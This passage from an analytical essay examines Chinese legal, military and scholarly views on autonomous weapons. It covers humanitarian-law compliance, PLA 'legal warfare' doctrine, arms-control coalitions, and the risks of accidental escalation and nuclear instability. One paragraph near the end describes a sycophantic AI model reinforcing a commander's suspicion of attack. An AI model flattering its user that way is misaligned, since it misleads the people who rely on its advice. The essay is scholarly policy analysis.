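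Zhu and Long regard proportionality as the main difficulty. They think autonomous weapons can easily satisfy it in space or the deep sea, where there are no civilians. In populated areas, weighing military need against civilian deaths takes complex moral reasoning about several courses of action and their likely effects, and in 2019 they judged that AI could not do it. (They state the rule more strictly than Protocol I does, requiring military necessity to exceed the expected harm, whereas the treaty prohibits only excessive harm.) The ICRC post also argues that AI weapons are unlikely to respect proportionality, but because machines lack human feelings and cannot really grasp what the right to life means. China's diplomats had expressed the same doubt in 2016.

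One reply is to let a person do the weighing before launch. The commander could decide that destroying an ammunition truck justifies a risk of at most two civilian deaths, and the munition would hold its fire because its estimate is six. Zhu and Long describe a similar idea from Scharre's book, an "ethical governor" that stops a weapon from acting illegally or immorally. A person would then make the value judgement, but it could not change after launch. If the ceasefire came while the munition was in the air, the limit of two deaths would still apply, even though destroying the truck would no longer justify even one.

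### Precautions

For the convoy, feasible precautions could include looking at the vehicles from a second angle, using a smaller warhead, or waiting to see whether the buses turn off towards a town in three kilometres. A munition can wait more easily than a pilot. It can stay in the air until its fuel runs low, whereas a pilot under fire may fear being shot down and feel pressed to strike immediately.

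Zhu and Long say little about this rule except that what it requires depends on the environment and the means available. If a working radio link would have let an officer look at the bus, attacking without asking was arguably a failure to take a feasible precaution. Asking was not feasible if the link was jammed, so whether the same munition was lawful could depend on the jamming. Even then, a commander who expected jamming could have taken another precaution by programming the munition to turn back when it lost contact.

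The ICRC post places the duty on people, which matters because most of the useful precautions come before launch: checking where refugees are moving, choosing the hour, shortening the stretch of road, and deciding what the munition should do if it detects a bus. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces have so far worked in roughly this way, generally using autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and often under human supervision. The ICRC warns that forces are loosening these limits on targets and locations, and a munition that seeks out trucks on a refugee route is a good example of what it fears.

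Calling off the attack is the hardest part, because with the link down only the software can detect that circumstances have changed. Zhu and Long, summarising Scharre, want people to remain able to intervene as a "fail-safe" or "circuit breaker", but nobody can do so in the convoy example. The munition would also fail China's 2022 standard for acceptable weapons, since nobody can suspend it.

### The Martens Clause

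Suppose the munition waits until the buses turn off, then destroys a truck well away from anyone else, killing the driver, a soldier who had not surrendered. No civilian is harmed, and the attack passes the other three tests. The remaining question is whether the principles of humanity and the public conscience allow a machine to choose to kill a man when no person has made that particular decision.

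The ICRC post comes close to saying that intelligent weapons cannot obey humanitarian law. It argues that people can repair and reprogram a machine repeatedly, but a human being has only one life. It concludes that states must totally prohibit highly lethal AI weapons, although non-lethal ones may be permissible. The post concedes that this reasoning may not persuade anyone because it is "not a legal argument, but an ethical one".

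The concession is odd because the Martens Clause exists to bring considerations of humanity into the law, and the same writers had listed it as one of their four tests for a new weapon. They could have used it to turn their ethical objection into a legal one but didn't. They may have thought the clause too weak to support a ban.

Zhu and Long report that Scharre calls public conscience a "fragile reed" for arms control, arguing that international law does not contain the concept, that nobody has a fixed standard for it, and that people's answers depend on the assumptions built into the question. The point about international law is wrong as they put it, because Article 1(2) of Protocol I, which binds China, explicitly refers to the dictates of public conscience. But the law neither defines the concept nor provides a way to measure it, which is a serious weakness.

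The philosopher Peter Asaro makes a related argument about dignity. He holds that an algorithm's decision to kill is arbitrary because no human has deliberated over it, and that it therefore violates human dignity even if it saves lives overall. Scharre replies that no law or military tradition has ever promised an enemy a dignified death, and that being torn apart by a bomb a person aimed is not dignified either. In his view, Asaro is objecting to war rather than to autonomous weapons. Zhu and Long report Scharre's reply without disputing it.

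Their silence on Scharre's treatment of the law is weak evidence that they agree with it. Their review mostly reports his opinions, but they do object when they disagree. They accuse him of a hegemonic American outlook for calling Syria and Iraq "rogue states", and of favouring Japan by using its name for the disputed Diaoyu Islands.

### Better than a frightened soldier

The argument for intelligent weapons starts from the fact that soldiers murder, torture and rape in war, often out of rage, fear or a wish for revenge. In Zhu and Long's account of Scharre's book, a well-programmed weapon would be a "perfect soldier" with none of these motives. It would kill when necessary, stop as soon as killing became illegal, and never tire or desert. It might also be more precise than today's guided weapons and so reduce casualties further, as those weapons did. A more modest version would leave soldiers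 in control of the weapon and use the software as a moral adviser that warns them before they commit a crime.

Two accidents in the review show why the comparison is difficult. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. In 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot air-defence system mistook a friendly Tornado aircraft for an anti-radiation missile and shot it down. Scharre attributes the first accident to too little trust in automation and the second to too much. Only the first supports the case for machines, and neither shows how often people or machines make mistakes.

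The comparison also mixes different kinds of wrongdoing. A munition can't torture prisoners because it can't take them, and most of the other crimes it would avoid are also ones that soldiers commit against people already in their power. The mistakes it might make happen when it selects targets. An army could therefore reduce such crimes while making more targeting mistakes.

Zhu and Long also give the opposing case, which is that soldiers sometimes spare an enemy out of pity. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected examples of these "naked soldier" moments, in which a soldier has an enemy in his sights but cannot bring himself to shoot. Scharre adds the case of a little girl scouting for the Taliban, whom a human soldier would pity but a machine would shoot. He also fears that people who never pull a trigger will feel less guilt and so allow more killing.

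These are strong moral arguments, but most are not about compliance with the law. A bathing soldier who has not surrendered is usually a lawful target, and a scout is one in some circumstances. A soldier who spares them out of pity does more than humanitarian law requires, and a machine could shoot in both cases without violating the principle of distinction.

Zhu and Long report the "perfect soldier" argument without endorsing it. The Chinese government came closer to endorsing it in 2022, when it claimed that military AI could serve a humanitarian purpose, though it did not say that autonomous weapons already obey the law better than people do.

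### The humanoid robot article

In July 2025 Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang raised these worries about humanoid robots in PLA Daily, which did not give their affiliations. They called military humanoids the most humanlike weapons so far and warned that their routine, large-scale use could lead to "indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths", followed by legal charges and moral condemnation. They wanted the military to conduct "ethical and legal research" to avoid "moral pitfalls", according to Dang, in *China’s military mouthpiece warns of ‘moral pitfalls’ of humanoid fighters*.

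Yuan, Ma and Yue also judged that military humanoids "clearly violate" the first law of robotics devised by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, which forbids a robot from injuring a human being or, through inaction, letting one come to harm. They were right, but so does any other robot built to kill, whether or not it is humanoid.

They seem to have seen the difficulty, because they proposed revising the laws. According to Red Hot Cyber's *China calls for ethical and legal review of military humanoid robots* (2025), a second-hand summary on a cybersecurity site, the revised laws would require robots to be subordinate to humans, respect them and protect them. Robots must also be able to limit the force they use, stop an attack when necessary and avoid indiscriminate harm, which the article linked to compliance with the laws of war.

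These design constraints are sensible but lack detail. They restate proportionality, precautions and distinction as abilities a robot must have, without indicating how engineers would build or test them. "Protect humans" also doesn't specify which humans a combat robot should protect and which it may shoot.

A tracked robot with the same gun, cameras and software as a humanoid would misidentify the same people, so the danger of indiscriminate killing does not come from the human shape. But the shape may bring other dangers. Mamak and Kowalczewska (2023) argue in *Military robots should not look like a humans* that human likeness creates additional risks to human life, which defeats the purpose of sending robots to war. A civilian might approach a humanoid for help, or a soldier might shoot a person he takes for a machine. Under China's civilian guidelines on intelligent robots, developers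 should not let robots pass for people, according to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*.

PLA Daily has also published enthusiastic views of humanoid robots. According to one commentary, summarised in OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are leading the charge into ‘intelligent warfare’*, they "combine tactical flexibility and strategic deterrence". The Reuters reporter Baptista described a July 2025 article in the newspaper, possibly the one that carried the warning, which predicted that humanoids would move "from supporting combat toward primary combat". The article discussed how a robot might be authorised to fire on a living target after a human had verified it.

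Human verification would be a real safeguard, because a person would handle the hardest part of distinction. But it works only until the target's status changes. A fighter may drop his rifle between the operator's check and the robot's arrival, and the robot would then have to recognise the surrender itself.

Baptista also described an August 2025 paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology in which six robots, working with troops in two assault teams, clear an occupied building room by room. The paper does not specify rules of engagement or explain how the robots would deal with civilians. A model of tactics need not cover everything, but those questions are especially important in this kind of mission.

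### Machines as such, or present technology

Some of the sceptics' objections would lose their force if the technology improved, and others would not.

| Objection | Who raises it | Would better technology answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software confuses civilian and military objects, and enemies can deceive it | Zhu and Long | Largely, at least in principle |
| It cannot tell a real surrender or wound from a fake one | Zhu and Long | Partly, though people also make this mistake |
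| It cannot weigh civilian lives against military advantage | Zhu and Long; the ICRC post | Disputed |
| It cannot understand the right to life | The ICRC post | Probably not |
| The law of war binds people, so people must keep life-and-death decisions | Zhu and Long, after Scharre | No |

Zhu and Long's objections mostly concern present technology. They conclude that current AI can hardly satisfy the law's core principles, but leave open whether future systems could, noting that machines had already beaten people at poker, quizzes and Go. Those successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Go has fixed rules and a winner, so a program can learn from the results of millions of games, but nobody can score millions of proportionality decisions, because lawyers disagree about the right answers. However, Zhu and Long's doubts about moral reasoning date from 2019, before AI systems could discuss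 such a case in fluent prose. Fluent discussion doesn't show that a system would judge soundly in combat, but a sceptic today would have to explain what such systems still lack.

The ICRC post objects to machines as such, arguing that however human they look, "they are still machines", and that it is almost impossible for them to understand what life means. Heller (2023), an international lawyer writing outside the Chinese debate, challenges this kind of argument, that machines can never comply because they lack human understanding and compassion. His position is stronger on most rules, because compliance depends on what the attacker does, such as sparing someone who is surrendering, whatever the attacker feels. Proportionality is the exception, or at least the hard case, because it depends on what an attacker expected and anticipated, which lawyers usually judge by what a reasonable commander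 would have concluded. That test is hard to apply to an attack in which no person reached a conclusion.

Better software would not remove the last objection in the table. Scharre argues, in a view Zhu and Long call incisive, that the law of war was always meant to restrain people, not machines, so it can keep restraining them only if they keep control of life-and-death decisions. The premise is sound, but the conclusion needs more support, because a commander who sends a munition to one road for one hour with strict limits has also made a life-and-death decision, only earlier and with less information.

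One of Scharre's proposals in the review is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In the convoy example, the ban would prohibit the munition from targeting the man with his hands up. The passengers on the bus would be no safer, because the munition could still attack the truck in front of them.

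## Humanitarian law as an instrument of competition

Chinese lawyers and officers who ask whether a machine can obey the law of war treat that law as a limit on fighting. The PLA's doctrine of "legal warfare" (法律战) also treats it as a way to win, by using law to justify the PLA's own actions and to constrain or discredit an opponent. Foreign readers may therefore suspect that Chinese legal arguments about autonomous weapons are only tactics.

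### The "three warfares"

The PLA wrote legal warfare into its Political Work Regulations in December 2003, as one of "three warfares" alongside public opinion warfare and psychological warfare. A Taiwanese military study, *從中共軍事法學原理研析法律戰發展軌跡* ("The development of legal warfare, analysed from Chinese military jurisprudence"), reproduces the clause, which lists the three warfares under wartime political work. The same list has separate entries for military justice, legal services and battlefield discipline. The PLA's political staff thus took on the job of using law against the enemy while keeping their older job of enforcing it on the PLA's own troops.

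Elsa Kania traced the doctrine's later development in 2016, in the Jamestown Foundation's *The PLA’s Latest Strategic Thinking on the Three Warfares*. In 2005 the CMC approved guidelines that brought the three warfares into the PLA's education and training. The guidelines are not public, so Kania worked from textbooks, among them the National Defense University's 2015 *Science of Military Strategy*, which divides the work as follows:

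- Public opinion warfare uses the media to weaken the enemy's will to fight and to keep one's own soldiers and civilians united.
- Psychological warfare undermines the enemy's resolve and decision-making, and tries to split the enemy into factions.
- Legal warfare uses national law, international law and the laws of war to gain "legal principle superiority" (法理优势) and make the adversary look illegitimate.

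According to another Taiwanese study, *共軍對我「法律戰」運用策略與推展作為之研析* ("The PLA's strategies for using legal warfare against us"), the PLA means to use chiefly the law of armed conflict, also called humanitarian law, as a weapon. Chin Chia-ming writes in Taiwan's *Defense Journal* that legal warfare depends on public opinion warfare because a legal argument wins support only if people hear it.

The 2015 textbook also gives officers four principles for legal warfare. They should protect national interests "as the highest standard", respect the basic principles of the law, centre their legal work on military operations, and use legal standards flexibly. Respect for the law can conflict with the national interest, and the wording strongly suggests that the national interest should prevail.

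These books are not orders, and Kania warns against reading them as official doctrine. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Unmasking the Devil in the Details* calls the influence of *Science of Military Strategy* on PLA leaders "almost impossible to gauge". An article in *War on the Rocks* argues that analysts should start from the Party, to which the PLA belongs, and not treat the three warfares as a purely military idea. That approach would fit the regulations, which place the three warfares under political work.

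### Law before, during and after fighting

The PLA's official press published a training text, *Legal Warfare: 100 Cases*, in 2004. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, released an English translation in May 2026, and The Washington Times (2026) quoted it at length. *Legal Warfare* says that legal warfare is "not simply aimed at achieving legal victory" and does not rely on judges for success. It says law cannot kill an enemy but is likely to weaken enemy forces and make military action more effective. It advises officers to choose laws that favour China, expose the adversary's awkward legal obligations, and use the adversary's own courts.

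In an article on legal warfare against Taiwan, Lin Shih-yu summarises the sequence in three phrases: law comes before force, force proceeds by law, and law continues when force stops.

Most legal warfare takes place before the fighting starts. In the Heritage Foundation's *Winning Without Fighting*, Dean Cheng describes how an early legal strike can weaken an opposing coalition while building support for one's own side. It may include "legal deterrence", or sanctions. During the war, the aim is to weaken enemy soldiers' and civilians' will to fight and to win sympathy abroad. Afterwards, the victor uses law to consolidate its gains. In the 2004 text, this includes stabilising occupied territory and winning over the population, partly through the courts.

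One of their main cases is China's 1958 shelling of Kinmen, a Taiwan-held island close to the Chinese coast. During the bombardment, China declared a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles and demanded that US ships get its permission before entering. It also declared that the United States was occupying the islands and Taiwan illegally. The shelling and the declaration had the same purpose, and a US captain who stayed outside the 12-mile line would have helped China whatever he thought of the legal claim.

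The 2004 casebook predates the diplomatic debate on autonomous weapons, but its sequence is easy to apply to them. Suppose a state has built munitions that keep searching for targets after jamming cuts their radio link. Before a war, its diplomats would seek a definition of banned weapons that excludes these munitions, and would present any rival that rejected the ban as reckless. During the war, its spokesmen would release footage of clean strikes on army trucks and call an enemy drone's attack on a bus indiscriminate. After the war, its prosecutors would charge the enemy commander who launched that drone.

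China's five-part test would serve the first of these steps well. That is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show that anyone designed the test for that purpose. *LOAC and Information Warfare in the Indo-Pacific*, an article from West Point's Lieber Institute, predicts that China will use claims about the law of war as information warfare in any regional conflict. The forecast comes from US military lawyers and is about the law of war in general.

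### The case for writing the rules

PLA writers justify legal warfare by arguing that rivals write rules that suit themselves, so a country that stays out of the drafting will have to live under rules made for somebody else. The Academy of Military Sciences' 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* introduced the term *huayuquan* (话语权) for what such a country lacks. Kania translates it as "discursive power", the ability to control the narrative in a given situation. A 2014 National Defense University coursebook cites as precedent American practices that it describes as similar. In a 2007 Taiwanese study, Chung Yung-fu likewise found that China had drawn its lessons from the two Gulf wars.

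The argument has some force when applied to autonomous weapons. The United States originally preferred the term "human judgement" to "human control", and said in 2018 that no fixed standard of appropriate judgement could fit every case. It cited the Phalanx gun, the Aegis naval system and the Patriot missile, all already in US service, as examples of useful autonomy. A rule built on these examples would restrict the US armed forces very little, but might restrict a latecomer with different weapons more.

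The argument supports taking part in the negotiations, but it doesn't justify any particular text. A definition that exempts China's weapons is no fairer than one that exempts America's. China also has little basis to complain of exclusion in the forum it prefers, since it can block any decision there.

Long Kun, who had reviewed Scharre's book with Zhu Qichao, turned this thinking into policy advice in a 2020 article with Xu Nengwu. They examined the obstacles to arms control for autonomous weapons and made proposals on humanitarian law. They advised China both to gain a stronger voice in the negotiations and to prepare for arms control to fail while speeding up its AI development.

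A cautious planner in almost any country would give the same advice, so it does not prove bad faith. A country that waits for the talks will be behind if they fail, while one that presses ahead will have wasted some money and must stop if they succeed. Falling behind looks much worse, so pressing ahead seems safer even to someone who hopes for a treaty.

If every major power reasons this way, each sees the others pressing ahead, concludes that the talks are likely to fail, and makes failure more likely by pressing ahead itself. A country that has spent heavily on the technology also has more to lose from a strict treaty, which will probably influence its negotiators. Long and Xu's two recommendations therefore work against each other over time, even if both are sincere.

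Long's position may not have changed since 2019, when he and Zhu doubted that the AI of the time could satisfy the core principles of humanitarian law. China could follow his advice to develop AI faster without fielding weapons that break the law, and some of that development could go into making weapons more discriminating. But he had moved from asking what the law permits to asking what China should do if states cannot agree on new law, and he answered that it should compete.

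### Coalitions over "human control"

Other Chinese scholars have applied the same scepticism to everybody else. In *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* (2023) ("Alliance politics over 'human control' in the global governance of lethal autonomous weapons"), published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Zhu Rongsheng, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Su Shi studied the negotiating blocs. They used documents from the UN expert group, 21 interviews with members of national delegations, and their notes from observing six of the group's meetings.

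They describe two coalitions. The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan submitted a joint paper in June 2021, and South Korea joined them for a list of voluntary "good practices" in March 2022. These states accept human oversight from development through testing to operation and want operators to be trained, but they do not want a new treaty. They maintain that fully autonomous lethal weapons do not yet exist, that existing weapons are under meaningful control, and that technical progress will reduce the remaining risks.

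A group of 13 opposes them. Its members include Argentina, Costa Rica, Nigeria, the Philippines, Kazakhstan and Palestine. Six states started the group in June 2021 because they found the Non-Aligned Movement too slow, and it had grown to 13 by December 2022. It wants a treaty that bans the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons and requires others to be predictable, reliable and explainable. Cuba and Pakistan, which are outside the group, also argue that the convention exists for disarmament, not for discussing the military benefits of such weapons.

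Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su give three causes for the split. First, rich states have the money, data and platforms to build these weapons, while poor ones fear they will never catch up. Second, poor states lack negotiators, and some sent one delegate, an intern or nobody. They rely on campaign groups for expertise, which draws them towards supporting a ban. Third, some states remember other countries testing weapons on their territory. The paper cites nuclear tests in the Pacific and Russia's trials of more than 200 weapons in Syria.

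The explanation is plausible, but the two interviews the paper cites for it date from April 2017, years before either coalition formed. It also leaves out an important case, China, which has the military capacity of a rich state but speaks for developing states in diplomacy. The paper places China in neither coalition and mentions its 2021 position paper only alongside NATO and US documents, as an example of major powers adopting soft ethical rules.

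The authors recommend putting "ethics first" (伦理先行) but doubt that any new protocol would impose strict human control. They call the ban on blinding lasers a "victory" of moral politics over power politics, but say it is limited because states may still use powerful lasers against satellites.

### One message abroad, another at home

In *Silver Tongued* (2026), a master's thesis at National Chengchi University in Taipei, Christina Haruka Ellis argues that the hedging is deliberate. Ellis coded 31 documents line by line, 15 aimed at international audiences and 16 at domestic ones. The codes cover legal framing, ethical framing and strategic reasons for regulation, with narrower headings such as human control, double standards and the arms race.

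Ellis concludes that China tailors what it says to its audience as "an intentional hedging strategy". It signals commitment to regulation abroad and keeps its freedom to govern the weapons on its own terms at home. The thesis gives disputes over definitions their own heading in the international chapter but not in the domestic one, which makes sense if definitions matter mainly as something to bargain over.

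But harm to humanity, human control and double standards appear as headings in both chapters, so the ethical concern is not meant only for foreign audiences. Intention is also hard to infer from comparing texts, because a diplomat and a PLA Daily columnist have different jobs and would write differently even without coordination. A similar study of American documents would help. If US diplomats and officers differ as much, the gap is normal for a bureaucracy.

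### Whether advantage rules out sincerity

The United States also uses law for advantage. In a 2017 *Military Review* article, Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer, describes how a contract served as a legal "weapon" by buying up imagery to keep it out of hostile hands. A US Air Force office sponsors research on using legal tools to achieve military objectives, under the heading *Impact of Lawfare on Warfare*. According to the Lieber Institute article, states and campaign groups often present new readings of the law of war as settled. Since nearly all participants in these negotiations use law for advantage, doing so does not prove that a participant is insincere.

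A rule can also last longer than the motive for it. China's claim to a 12-mile territorial sea helped its gunners in 1958, when the United States recognised only three miles. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allowed every coastal state up to 12 miles, and the United States claimed 12 for itself in 1988. That limit now also caps the territorial sea that China may lawfully claim.

A state bound by a treaty may still not comply with it, however. When an arbitral tribunal ruled against China over the South China Sea in 2016, official media called the process a "farce", and China's ambassador in Washington said that China was defending international law by refusing to accept the ruling. This is the best evidence for the sceptics, because China had already joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and rejected the ruling when it went against its interests.

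Legal warfare gives the PLA a selfish reason to obey the law, since atrocities by its own troops would ruin its case. Chung reports that the PLA requires its soldiers to know the law of armed conflict. But this incentive is strongest where outsiders can see the violation. They can see that a munition hit a bus, for example, but can't easily tell whether an operator could have recalled it. The incentive is therefore weakest for human control, which China says matters most.

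China would give better evidence of sincerity by accepting a rule that restricted its own military than by making more speeches in favour of human control. One example would be a ban on lethal weapons that nobody can stop, accepted while the PLA wanted to field one. A government interested only in advantage would make the same speeches, but it would accept such a rule only if the rule hurt rivals more.

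China's treatment of its partners would also be informative, since criticising Russia for an unlawful autonomous attack would bring it little benefit and some diplomatic trouble. The timing of changes in China's position matters too. China narrowed its definition between 2016 and 2018, as its own drone programmes advanced. This fits the view that its position is calculated, although diplomats may simply have refined a vague text. A reversal that followed the development of a particular weapon would be harder to excuse.

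The most direct evidence would come from inside the PLA. It would show whether instructors teach officers when to call off an attack that looks lawful or only how to justify it afterwards, and whether a legal adviser has ever blocked a weapon that commanders wanted. Such a refusal would appear in an Article 36 review, which China has no duty to publish.

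## Warnings of accidental escalation and loss of control

An autonomous weapon could comply fully with humanitarian law and still help start a war that neither side wanted. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare, most of them by authors who work for the PLA or the defence industry. Almost every article that discusses escalation argues that AI would make it harder to control.

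These warnings contradict what the PLA teaches about crises. Chinese military theory treats a well-managed crisis as an opportunity, and PLA guidance from 2013 says that measured escalation can serve political goals. Chinese strategists have been confident about controlling conventional crises, but less so about nuclear ones. If the articles Bresnick sampled are right, AI undermines that confidence and makes dangerous manoeuvres near foreign ships and aircraft less worth the risk. Bresnick cautions that the articles are not authoritative guidance, and he saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its approach.

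CSET had found the same fear in 58 Chinese journal articles from 2016 to 2020, most often as a worry that AI would cause miscalculation or weaken a country's ability to retaliate. The two reviews are not fully independent, because Bresnick works at CSET and both drew on the same professional circles. CSET also found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, and compared this to the Cold War panic over a "missile gap". Some of the fear therefore concerns weapons that the United States may not have, but it can still do harm, because a government that thinks it is behind may field weapons before they are ready.

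The fullest collection of Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons is an annotated bibliography, *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023). The European Leadership Network, a security NGO, commissioned it from two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who translated dozens of passages and sorted them by application, benefit, risk and remedy. They found that Chinese authors write mostly about other countries' nuclear forces. Some of the analysis is borrowed. Two PLA analysts, for example, follow a 2019 article by the Western scholar James Johnson. The bibliography is good evidence of what Chinese experts fear but contains little about how China runs its own arsenal.

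### Decisions too fast for diplomacy

According to the argument about speed, one reason militaries buy AI is that it reacts faster than people. A force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, so both sides let machines make more of the decisions. A clash can then go through several rounds before either government knows it has begun.

The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) called such clashes "flash wars", a term a European analyst had used the year before. It predicted that they would come with hypersonic weapons and swarms, when autonomous fighting between intelligent systems "might be the only way out". As evidence of the speed gap between humans and machines, it cited a simulated air battle from 2016 in which software beat a human pilot by reacting 250 times faster.

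The association also said that soldiers remain the ultimate decision makers, and that the biggest challenge is ensuring that people can take over at any time. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if the fighting is too fast for people to take part in, it is also too fast for them to take over in time to make a difference.

China may also deliberately delay diplomacy during a crisis. Bresnick notes that China cut off military channels after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and that its officials did not answer the US defence secretary's calls during the 2023 spy balloon incident. Using silence to apply pressure would make it hard for China to stop a fight between autonomous systems.

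### Two unmanned vessels

An invented encounter shows how autonomous systems could produce a shot that nobody ordered. Suppose that China and the United States each keep an armed unmanned vessel near a disputed reef, and that each navy has programmed its vessel only to defend itself:

- The Chinese vessel switches on its targeting radar when another vessel comes within 1,200 metres.
- The American vessel jams any targeting radar that locks on to it.
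- The Chinese vessel fires at any vessel that jams it while approaching.

One morning the two vessels head towards each other at 15 metres per second each, so the gap closes by 30 metres every second.

| Time | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1,200 m | The Chinese vessel switches on its targeting radar |
| 2 seconds | 1,140 m | The American vessel starts jamming |
| 4 seconds | 1,080 m | The Chinese software classifies the American vessel as hostile |
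| 6 seconds | 1,020 m | The Chinese vessel fires |
| 10 seconds | 900 m | The first alert reaches the Chinese operator on shore |

Both programs worked correctly, following rules that both navies could honestly call defensive. The danger came from the combination of the two sets of rules, which neither navy could have tested because neither knew the other's.

Putting the operator in charge would be expensive. If she needs a minute to understand the alert, she can decide 70 seconds after the radar comes on, but the vessels would meet after 40:

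1,200 ÷ 30 = 40 seconds

To give her time, the Chinese vessel would have to react at 2,100 metres (30 × 70), which would mean many more confrontations in busy waters. Turning away when jammed would be safer, but a navy that has sent a vessel to assert a claim may not want it to retreat from every jammer.

The American commander sees that a Chinese vessel has opened fire but cannot tell whether an officer ordered it. If she concludes that the attack was deliberate and orders a strike on the vessel's crewed mother ship, sailors will die. An author whom Su and Yuan translate lists three sources of misjudgement, one of which is that others may misread the intention behind an AI system's actions.

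The software fired during a chance meeting, but a person would have escalated the shot into a battle by giving that order. For the fight to grow without human decisions, other drones and missile batteries would also need permission to return fire automatically. Some papers in Bresnick's sample warn that autonomous systems could push the two sides towards "infinite escalation", but they can escalate on their own only as far as commanders have delegated the authority to attack. Outsiders cannot see how far the PLA has delegated it.

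### Misread data and faulty advice

Machines can also contribute to a war by giving decision-makers wrong information. Zhu Rongsheng, who co-wrote the study of coalitions over "human control", describes several ways this could happen in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* (2023) ("The international security challenges of AI and their governance"), written with Feng Ziwen and two other scholars. The paper reviews a largely Western literature.

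Bias in the training data may lead a system to give bad advice, which a commander then follows. An enemy may also corrupt the data so that the system reports something false and lures its owner into a trap. One cited author adds that commanders often cannot check a warning independently. If the software reports that hidden mobile missile launchers are leaving their base, an officer may have no other evidence.

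Good advice from AI can also be dangerous. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues point out that AI may recommend a move so unexpected that the opponent cannot work out its purpose. Suppose a system advises sending submarines to sea early because it predicts a storm at their base. During a crisis, the other side may well see their departure as a hostile move.

Chinese writers also worry that a leader who expects military AI to always be reliable and extremely effective may make more reckless shows of force. PLA Daily's warning about AI "sycophancy" applies to escalation too. If a commander already suspects an attack, a sycophantic model's answers will confirm his suspicion, and the more often he asks, the surer he will become.

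All this could happen without autonomous weapons. A rule requiring human approval for every attack gives little protection if a person approves an attack because of a false report.

### Force without soldiers at risk

Wu and Qiao expected cheaper wars to be more frequent, as did China's diplomats in 2016. An author in Su and Yuan's bibliography expects autonomous weapons to change the costs and benefits of war and "greatly reduce the threshold" for it.

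The political argument is that a government faces less opposition at home when it risks no soldiers, so it uses force sooner and in more places. This leads to more clashes, any of which could escalate.

But the loss of a machine also creates less pressure to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an unmanned US surveillance aircraft, and Donald Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone. He might have decided differently if Iran had killed a crew. One case proves little, but it shows that the absence of soldiers can lower the risk of escalation as well as raise it. If unmanned vessels made incidents ten times as common but each a tenth as likely to lead to war, the total risk would be about the same. The Chinese authors give good reasons to expect more incidents but say less about whether each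 would be as dangerous.

### Nuclear warning and retaliation

Chinese authors describe three main ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons. AI could analyse intelligence and warn of attacks, improve the command system, or give launchers more autonomy. One author thinks autonomous launchers are technically achievable and says the main obstacles are reliability, legal and moral opinion, and the military's lack of trust.

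False alarms are the most direct danger. According to one passage in the bibliography, intelligent warning systems make it harder for people to stop a mistaken alert. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. He distrusted the system partly because it was new. An officer may find it much harder to overrule software that has been right for ten years and cannot explain its conclusions.

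AI in conventional forces could also cause a nuclear war by threatening the weapons a country keeps for retaliation. Nuclear deterrence depends on "second-strike capability", the ability to absorb an attack and still hit back. China's arsenal is growing quickly but is still small compared with those of the United States and Russia, so China has more reason to worry about this risk.

Take an invented country with 40 mobile nuclear launchers. If an enemy can find and destroy half of them in a first strike, 20 survive. If AI makes the enemy's satellites and drones so good at finding launchers that it can destroy 90 percent, the number falls to four:

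40 × 0.1 = 4 launchers

Missile defences that stop half the missiles would leave the equivalent of two. In a crisis, the country's leaders might then feel that they must fire first or lose the ability to fire at all. They might feel this even if the enemy's real success rate were 50 percent, as long as they believed it was 90. One author argues that AI need only weaken the credibility of retaliation, not destroy the basis of deterrence. Another fears "unilateral assured destruction" (单方面确保摧毁), in which only one side remains vulnerable.

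The weaker country would probably act before the crisis. To have 20 launchers survive again, it would need 200, and building them would alarm its rival. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues mention other options, such as attacking the enemy's sensors or deceiving them. These might protect the launchers but would also make the country's behaviour harder to predict.

The bibliography includes two further routes to nuclear use. Autonomous software could search an enemy's networks for weaknesses and attack its nuclear command system, turning a cyber conflict into a nuclear crisis. A state losing an intelligentized conventional war might also use tactical nuclear weapons to regain the initiative. The second route could occur even if the AI worked as intended, because the losing state would be desperate.

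Su and Yuan report a general but unofficial consensus among Chinese policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that, at the strategic level, AI should only assist people, however fast it develops. Some authors want nuclear states to go further and prohibit AI in nuclear command systems, bar unmanned vehicles from carrying nuclear weapons, and agree not to attack nuclear facilities with autonomous weapons. Others in the same collection want to use AI to improve nuclear command, so the consensus covers the final decision but not everything that leads up to it.

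### The case that AI could steady a crisis

Some Chinese scholars do not accept the pessimistic view. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues report an argument that AI could strengthen stability by improving intelligence. Nuclear states often misjudge each other because they lack trust and information. If a government can see that its rival's missiles are still in their bases, it has less reason to fear a surprise attack. Better monitoring could also make threats and reassurances more credible and help inspectors verify what each side has.

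Satellite images that locate all of a rival's launchers can reassure a government that none is moving, but the government could also use them to target a strike. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues give a partial answer when they write that a country whose missile silos an enemy can find may strengthen them to survive an attack. That would not help protect mobile launchers, which survive by staying hidden.

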